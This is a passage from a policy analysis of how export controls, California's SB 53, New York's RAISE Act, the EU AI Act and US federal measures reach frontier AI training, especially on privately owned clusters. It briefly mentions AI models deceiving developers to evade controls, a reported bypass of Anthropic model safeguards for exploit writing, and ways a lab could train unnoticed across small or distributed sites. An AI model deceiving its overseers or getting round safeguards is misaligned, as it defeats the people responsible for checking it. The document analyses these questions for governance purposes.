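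A low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' total computing power. BIS says it wants to prevent them from running advanced models as well as training them, and a few thousand chips can serve many users. The threshold also covers the smaller foreign clusters that newspapers have uncovered. If Blackwell chips were only as fast as H100s, the 2,300 that INF Tech was to use in Jakarta would total about 36 million TPP, three times the limit, and the 15,000 in Osaka, most of them available to Tencent, would total about 237 million.

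To keep customers from avoiding the limit by renting from several places, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without crossing the threshold at any of them. Working as one cluster, the 7,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two years, but connecting them would probably make the sites linked. Splitting the chips across sites is more useful for experiments and for serving users, which don't need all the chips to work together.

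The aggregation rules may be awkward for cloud companies with many sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that these companies consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the aggregation method as points industry should comment on.

### When the chips are already there

The rule also covers data centers that take on Chinese customers after the chips are sold, so control doesn't rest only on what the supplier knew at the time of sale. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if the item doesn't move. Under section 744.24, a data center that starts providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies must therefore get a license itself. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they were a party to the original sale.

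American chips also remain controlled when they are built into foreign-made servers. The EAR normally exclude a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually 25 percent or less, but Section 744.24 has no such minimum.

Data centers that provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a license. Operators that continue without one face "future export restrictions." Losing its chip supply would be a severe penalty for a company that buys new chips every year, but one that has all the chips it needs could decide to keep its Chinese customers and accept the restrictions.

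### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted to an unauthorized buyer or country. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores older license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

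Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the five-country license, provided that BIS receives reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them. An American lab that ships its own chips to its own building in Malaysia would therefore file the reports itself, but a server maker that ships directly to the lab's site would file them for that shipment. Whoever moves the chips does the reporting, so the reports presumably describe shipments and recipients, not what the lab trains.

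This exclusion does not apply to section 744.24. An American cloud company needs a license to send chips to Malaysia if it will rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies, but not if it serves customers from elsewhere. The table shows how the rules apply to new chips in Malaysia and in Japan, which is not one of the five countries. It leaves out special cases such as recommender systems.

| Who gets the chips, and for whom | License for Malaysia? | License for Japan? |
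|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean company, to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| A Singaporean company, to rent 1,000 H100s to Singaporean customers | Yes | No |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary, for its own use | Yes, under the older headquarters test | Yes, under the older headquarters test |
| An American cloud company, to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| An American lab, for its own use | No, but BIS receives monthly reports | No, and no reports |

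BIS also made it harder for some companies to have their own chips manufactured. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centers, and therefore strictly controlled, unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a license. Without this change, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and ordered them from a factory in a third country.

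### The end of the control on model weights

BIS used the same rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement. Companies that send chips to most countries can now rely on a regulation instead of BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The rescission also removed ECCN 4E091, the export classification for the weights of the largest closed models. A lab can therefore train such a model in the United States and copy its weights to an office in a friendly country without a license under this classification. The change has little immediate effect because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the export rules now have no control designed for the weights that a large training run produces.

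### Clusters and training runs outside the rule

Section 744.24 adds little to the rules for a Chinese company that wants to buy chips for its own cluster abroad. The headquarters test of 2023 already required a license for that, and BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of it. Beijing had criticized the guidance in which BIS restated that test, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

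The rule is harder to apply to Chinese-owned clusters that already have their chips. The May 2026 guidance let "bona fide" operators keep using them until BIS decided otherwise. Read literally, section 744.24 could apply to some of these operators, since a Malaysian subsidiary that runs models for its parent in Shanghai provides computing power to a company headquartered in China. It is less clear whether BIS meant to treat a company's use of its own cluster as a service, or how the 90-day deadline would fit with the earlier permission.

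The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because they aren't exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, although a rule on military use might still apply. This could push some Chinese customers toward American data centers. The US government could more easily order a provider there to cut off a customer, but the provider would have no general duty to identify its customers, because the Commerce Department never finalized its 2024 proposal to require this.

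An American lab that trains abroad on its own chips is also largely unaffected. In Japan or Germany, it needs no license and its suppliers have nothing to report. In the five countries, which do not include Israel, BIS would learn from the monthly reports that the lab had received chips, and perhaps how many. This is more than BIS learns about a private cluster in the United States. It could help BIS tell which labs have the capacity for a very large training run, but not whether a run has taken place.

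Licenses might sometimes produce more information. In January 2026, BIS attached conditions about remote users and customer checks to sales of H200s to China, and it could do the same for a Malaysian data center operator that wants to serve Alibaba. It could even require the operator to report large training runs. But its description of section 744.24 doesn't commit it to do so, and such a condition would apply only to data centers with Chinese customers.

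### Legal authority

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes from BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing that the export rules did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries. Sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act had said the same. This raises the question of how BIS could issue the rule while the bill was still in the Senate.

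The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for the chips rather than for remote access to them. In an unrelated rule from the same month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS explains that the Export Control Reform Act lets it regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers and restrict them for end uses that threaten national security. On this reasoning, serving a large Chinese customer is a restricted use of a chip, much as putting the chip in a missile would be. Lawyers at Wiley think the data center rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not overturn it.

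This argument is strong for new shipments, which are plainly exports, and BIS has often made exports depend on how they will be used. It is weaker for a data center that bought its chips lawfully and has served the same Chinese customer for years. The end user and end use have not changed, so it is hard to identify a transfer. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with restrictions on future exports. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over these operators because it would regulate remote access itself.

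BIS also takes positions on whether earlier data centers with remote Chinese users were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls these positions "significant but contestable." Operators that relied on BIS's published opinions have a good defense against any charge that they broke the rules at the time.

Commerce has a stronger legal basis for skipping advance consultation. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act to do so, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Act also exempts export rules from most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation in court, so companies that object may have a better chance if they submit comments than if they sue.

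### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. (An executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

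The statement came during a public quarrel over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to protect relations with China.

In a joint reply reported by ABC News, Commerce and the Justice Department said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police. This account answers the charge that Commerce did nothing, but it also shows that the sales stopped only about a year after the investigation began.

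Because BIS issued the rule under its own legal powers, who wrote it probably matters more for how well it works than for whether it is valid. BIS staff will have to process the applications and interpret terms that other officials chose, such as "linked data centers".

### Enforcement and cost

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called the rule an important step that closed a loophole China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

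Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) is more skeptical, noting that BIS did not publish separate evidence for each of the five countries or show that new licenses would prevent more diversion than better enforcement of the old rules. The evidence is easier to find for some countries than for others. The Megaspeed case involves Singapore and Malaysia, and the servers that OBON reportedly received went to Thailand, but none of the best-known cases involves Brazil.

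One advantage of licenses over investigations is that BIS can check an order before the chips leave. An official who had to approve OBON's order, for example, could have asked where in Thailand the power would come from. But a license will not stop a smuggler who lies about the destination, and BIS would still need people to visit the sites and count the chips.

Section 744.24 is harder to enforce because the relevant facts are in contracts between foreign companies. BIS may be unable to inspect a data center in Jakarta or demand its customer list. The headquarters test also remains easy to get wrong. If Megaspeed rents chips from a data center, the operator may see only a Singaporean customer, but it must find out who rents from Megaspeed. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion, which may persuade some to help.

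Much of the burden will fall on companies with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian cloud company must now get a license for every shipment of advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same country can import the same chips without one if BIS receives monthly reports. This exclusion spares BIS from reviewing many applications for companies it already knows, but it gives American companies an advantage over local ones. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

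## 2025 and 2026: duties that fall on the developer, whoever owns the chips

The export rules largely don't restrict an American lab that trains on its own chips at home or in a friendly country, but a legislature can still regulate the lab directly. A law that requires everyone who trains a model above a certain size to publish a safety plan applies whether the lab rents its chips, leases a whole site or owns everything. Such laws are the best answer to the worry that oversight will fail once labs leave the cloud. California, New York and the European Union have all passed them, and none of these laws treats SpaceXAI, which owns its chips, differently from OpenAI, which rents.

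### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It drops SB 1047's duties for cluster operators and regulates only developers.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes further training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first stage of a model and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold. Because the definition includes runs that have only started, a lab can become a frontier developer on the first day of training, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has become one.

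A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" under the law, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a report when releasing a new model | Yes, with basic facts | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
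| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty in SB 53 for breaking the reporting rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

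A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident has to involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

SB 53 goes further than most AI laws on models that a developer keeps to itself. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. These duties apply whether the model is on a private cluster or on rented chips.

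Smaller frontier developers have almost no duties for a model they don't release, apart from reporting incidents. An incident usually has to cause harm before it counts. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, as long as the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days after discovering such behavior to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even if nobody else has seen the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority.

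SB 53 does not specify where the developer, its chips or its customers must be. A San Francisco lab has the same duties whether it trains a model in California, Nevada or overseas. California would find it much harder to enforce the law against a company with no staff, offices or customers in the state.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

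The amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers. The original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a $500 million revenue test replaced the compute-cost test for developers.

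Because of this change, a lab with no products or revenue stays out of the heavier tier, even if it has spent $200 million of investors' money on a training run. Under a test based on spending, it would have been a covered developer.

New York will have a stronger regulator than California. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and the law sets up an oversight office within the department. Developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The department might be able to use its rulemaking power to get more detail on training runs than the statute requires. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one, according to Governor Hochul's signing announcement. For a company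 just above the revenue threshold, even the higher penalty is only 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It plainly covers a model sold to New Yorkers. It is less clear whether a lab "develops" a model where its researchers work or where its chips are. If the chips count, a California lab could come under the act by training at a site in New York, such as the one Fluidstack plans for Anthropic. The act would not cover a lab with no staff, chips or users in New York.

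### The federal challenge to state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order has the attorney general sue states over AI laws that the attorney general deems unconstitutional, and it ties some federal funding to states' AI legislation, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). It also directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state ones (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

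The order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That would take an act of Congress or a court decision. SB 53 allows for the possibility that federal law could displace it, and lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule.

In July 2026, a federal bill on the transparency and testing of frontier models was still a discussion draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act*, shares some terms with SB 53, including "affiliate" and "catastrophic risks." If Congress replaces the state laws, the effect on private clusters will depend mostly on whether the federal law measures developers by revenue or by what they spend and train.

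### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could fine those developers from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. By Heim and colleagues' ratio of chips to days, this much computation would take 6,000 H100s 90 days and Colossus 2 about nine hours. The Act's preamble counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including any the developer uses to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 does not mention such data.

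The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they plan their computing power in advance. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate and test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

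This is the closest equivalent in current law to the reporting duty in Biden's revoked order, because it requires a developer to tell a government about a model based solely on the size of the training run. The duty applies only to a "provider," which in practice means a developer that places its model on the EU market. An American company that trains in Texas and sells in Germany is therefore a provider, but a company that trains in France and sells nowhere in the EU is not.

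Two exclusions reinforce this. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. A commercial lab might not qualify, since it presumably intends to make money eventually. But the Act also excludes all research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a commercial lab can rely on this until it releases the model.

The preamble makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others in the EU and do not affect people's rights. A lab that used an unreleased model to help its own researchers in Paris write code could probably rely on this. But if a company builds its model into a product or service for others in the EU, the preamble treats the model as being on the market, even if customers never get direct access to it.

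| Law | Size that triggers the main duties | Territorial reach | Models that the developer never releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | No condition in the text | Large developers must manage and report risks from internal use; others report incidents |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Probably much as in California, whose text it largely follows |
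| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developers anywhere that place a model on the EU market | Generally outside the Act |

### A lab without products

Suppose a California company raises $3 billion, buys 100,000 H100s and houses them in its own building. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 108 days. It has no customers and keeps the model on its own servers.

The company is a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one. SB 53 does not define gross revenues, but money from selling shares is not revenue in the ordinary sense. Even if interest on the $3 billion counted, it would be only $120 million a year at 4 percent. The company therefore does not have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risks. Because it releases nothing, it does not have to publish a report on the model either. It does have to report a serious incident, but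 SB 53 sets no civil penalty if a company of this kind fails to do so.

The company's position in New York would be much the same, if the act applied to it at all. In the EU, the company would have no duties, although its model is 20 times over the threshold. None of the three laws would require it to tell a government that the run had taken place. Safe Superintelligence resembles this company in some respects. It has said it will not sell products before it has built a safe superintelligent AI.

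The company could lose its light treatment in several ways. A parent with high revenue would make it a large developer, because the revenue test includes the revenue of anyone who controls the developer or is under common control with it. A minority investor, such as a chip maker or a venture fund, normally would not. If the company began selling access to the model, it would immediately have to publish a report under California law, and if it sold in the EU, it would also have to notify the Commission. California's heavier duties would come later, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A company that earned its first $600 million in 2027 would become a large developer in January 2028.

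The revenue threshold is defensible. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier," and revenue is easy to check from accounts and tax returns. But few companies that can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP are small in the usual sense, and revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a lab funded by investment. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. The department could recommend counting capital or spending on compute, though the legislature would have to pass the change.

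The EU's choice is harder to fix. The Act is a law about products, and its drafters wanted to exempt research. Extending it to unreleased models would mean regulating work inside laboratories, which usually poses less risk to the public. The argument for leaving out unreleased models is weaker for the most capable ones, because someone could steal their weights and they could cause harm while their developer is using them. SB 53 covers internal use for this reason.

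### Who counts the operations

Even a large developer that sells worldwide works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. No law requires its chip supplier, landlord or cloud company to confirm its calculation.

If a developer rents its chips, California's attorney general could at least compare the developer's figure with the cloud company's bills. A developer with its own cluster has no such bills, so its records are harder to verify even if the law gives renters and owners identical duties.

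SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, how it is managed and, for large developers, compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not clearly cover a developer that understates its computing power, and it certainly does not cover one that says nothing about it.

The EU requires more paperwork. A developer must record how much computation the training took, how long it lasted and how much energy the model used, and must give the Commission these documents on request. A measured energy figure could serve as a second check on the computation figure, because the power company has its own meter readings. But when energy use is unknown, the Act allows a developer to estimate it from computing power, and the two figures then come from the same source.

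The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk without waiting for the developer. It can order access to the model and evaluate it. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model on a private cluster, so these powers work best after release, when outsiders can test what the model can do and judge whether its developer's figures are plausible.

California relies more on employees. A frontier developer of any size may not punish staff who handle the risk of critical incidents for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority that its activities pose a serious danger or that it has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. An engineer who runs the cluster, and would know the real number of chip-hours, may not be in this group, but older California law also protects ordinary employees who report violations. Heim and colleagues had suggested whistleblower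 schemes for cases where a developer is its own provider. Such schemes depend on someone at the lab knowing about the violation and being willing to report it, which is hard to expect at a company whose few dozen employees all own shares in it.

California law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model or company is covered. Total computation is hard for outsiders to verify if the developer owns its chips. The speed of a cluster is easier to verify because an inspector can count chips, and SB 1047 and the revoked federal order both used this measure.

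### The voluntary federal framework

The United States has no federal law like SB 53. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

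Whether a model qualifies depends on its ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. The tests can identify a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of who owns the chips. But someone has to run the tests, so the government needs the model, or at least needs to know it exists. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, but does not have to.

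The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the government defines the covered models too narrowly. A lab with no plans to release a model would have little reason to join, since the review is built around a release date.

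Outsiders cannot check how the government has filled in the details. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

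### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a developer's consent. On June 12, Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied everywhere, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

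Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a US company that had raised concerns with senior officials. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave them unrestricted help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

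Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned the next day.

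The same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment." The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. The two June cases support this view for companies that want to sell a model, because those companies have a lot to lose from a delay.

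The legal basis is shaky. Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act about emerging technologies and on a BIS rule about military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The letter also treated access over a network as an export, although BIS had said since 2009 that remote access to computing services generally was not. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to.

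A letter of this kind could in principle apply to a lab that owns its chips and has released nothing. The lab would then need a license to give foreign researchers or an overseas office access to the model. BIS withdrew its standing control on model weights in November, but it could still send letters to individual companies, or publish a temporary control on models with particular capabilities, as Mayer Brown suggests. Neither measure would prevent American staff in the United States from continuing to train the model.

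But Commerce would first have to know about the model. It acted against Anthropic shortly after the company had released the models and others had tested them. If a private lab kept a similar model on its own cluster, Commerce could probably learn of it only from an employee or a spy.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

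The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The signatories agreed on dates in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish their work.

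For signatories that train on their own chips, such an auditor could partly fill the role of a cloud provider. An auditor with access to the usage logs at Colossus 2 could check how much computation a run had taken. The published commitments don't require this, because the auditor's job is to assess the safety controls, not to measure compute. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and the company chooses and presumably pays it.

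Signing the Accord was optional. A lab that has not signed, has no revenue and keeps its models to itself has made none of these promises, and no general federal rule requires it to hire an auditor or disclose a training run.

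## What outsiders can learn about a private data center, and proposals to make owners report

A government looking for an undisclosed training run on a private cluster has to start with what outsiders can see. A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling equipment, a power supply and usually loans, so it tends to leave public records well before any training begins. These records can show roughly where a cluster is and how large it is, but not which model a lab is training or how that model behaves. Some proposals would therefore require owners and chip sellers to report more, or use the chips themselves to confirm the chips' location.

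### Satellite images

Satellite images are the easiest way to follow the construction of a large site. Epoch AI uses them to identify the buildings, substation, generators and cooling equipment at Colossus 1, the $12.9 billion Memphis cluster that SpaceXAI owns. But the images did not reveal that the cluster had a new user. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity, and when Epoch AI checked in June, it found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels next to the facility.

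A cluster can also appear with little warning. xAI put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory, so outsiders had no new building to notice in the few months before the first chips were running.

A data center's size is harder to judge than its location. Analysts typically estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then its computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100-equivalents. If its power estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4, which is within its usual margin of error, the site would have about 110,000 more. By Heim and colleagues' ratio of chips to days, those additional chips alone could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 49 days.

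### Permits, power and energy reports

Public records also cover part of the Memphis site's power supply. In November 2024, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the city, approved 150 MW for the site. By February 2025, xAI had doubled the size of the cluster, partly by running gas turbines next to it, so the grid approval had become a poor guide to the site's size.

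Air permits should have filled this gap, because large turbines normally need them. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposed the project, counted 35 turbines from the air, and its thermal images showed 33 of them giving off heat. xAI had applied for a permit covering 15. The county health department granted that permit in July, about ten months after the first 100,000 chips were running. Outsiders learned more from the flight than from the permit, but neither showed what the electricity was used for.

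The European Union asks for energy figures directly. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report once a year on matters such as their power capacity, energy consumption and water use. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, the threshold is equivalent to:

0.5 MW × (276,000 ÷ 340 MW) ≈ 406 H100-equivalents

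Any cluster that could train a frontier model is far above this threshold, whether its owner uses it or rents it out. But the public database gives only totals for countries and the EU as a whole, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The figures also come late, since a site would have until May 2027 to report the energy it used in January 2026. A cluster like Colossus 1 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days, and in an annual total those days would look much the same as 20 days of answering users' questions.

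The US Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics office, collects data on electricity sales from utilities by broad class of customer, so a single data center's use is included in a state's commercial or industrial total and can't be identified. In early 2024, the agency ordered cryptocurrency miners, who also run warehouses full of specialized computers, to report their power use. A mining company and a trade group sued, objecting largely to the emergency procedure, which had skipped the usual public comment period. Within weeks, the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received. A survey of AI data centers that followed the normal steps might fare better.

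### Filings and chip sales

Company filings can reveal a data center before it is built. TeraWulf, for example, disclosed its 401 MW lease in Kentucky, and in December 2026 it was planning to sell $5 billion of bonds to build the site. A regulator who learns of a data center from a lease or bond sale has months to ask questions before it is finished, unlike one who first sees the completed building in a satellite image. But a lab that stays private may publish nothing comparable.

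Estimates based on chip sales also cover private companies, but they have wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, the gap between the low and high ends of the 90 percent range is more than three times the capacity of Colossus 1.

Import records can be more exact, but they take time to interpret. Megaspeed's imports began in 2023, but Bloomberg didn't publish the totals until December 2025. The following September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer, a figure that matches Megaspeed's.

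### How much could stay out of sight

All of these methods work best on very large sites. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that the world has hundreds of data centers above 10 MW, so one more would hardly attract attention. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, 10 MW of computing equipment supports about 8,100 H100-equivalents. A lab with one such site would need about 22 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, or about 14 months with chips as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene. With the older Colossus 1 chips, it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about nine weeks.

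A frontier lab is unlikely to wait 22 months, since its rivals would be far ahead by then. But a lab with eight 10 MW sites could finish in under three months if it could train one model across all of them without losing efficiency.

### Training across several sites

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which distant groups of chips exchange results far less often than in ordinary training. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for several hundred steps. The sites then send one another the net changes to their weights, average them, and start the next round from the same updated model. In their tests, DiLoCo with eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data, but the models were small, with at most 400 million weights.

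The start-up Prime Intellect tried a version of this over the internet in 2024. It trained a model called INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The model processed 1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total was:

6 × 10^10 weights × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

The first number includes the factor of six. This is about 1/1,700 of 10^26. It shows that the method works over ordinary connections, but not that it works for a frontier model.

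The network would not necessarily be the obstacle at larger sizes. Suppose a lab trains a model with 1 trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. Sending a full set of changes over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes:

(10^12 × 16 bits) ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 160 seconds

If the sites train for an hour between exchanges, sending the changes adds less than 5 percent to the training time. A group of sites like this would not have counted as one cluster under either Order 14110 or BIS's later proposal, because both required faster links.

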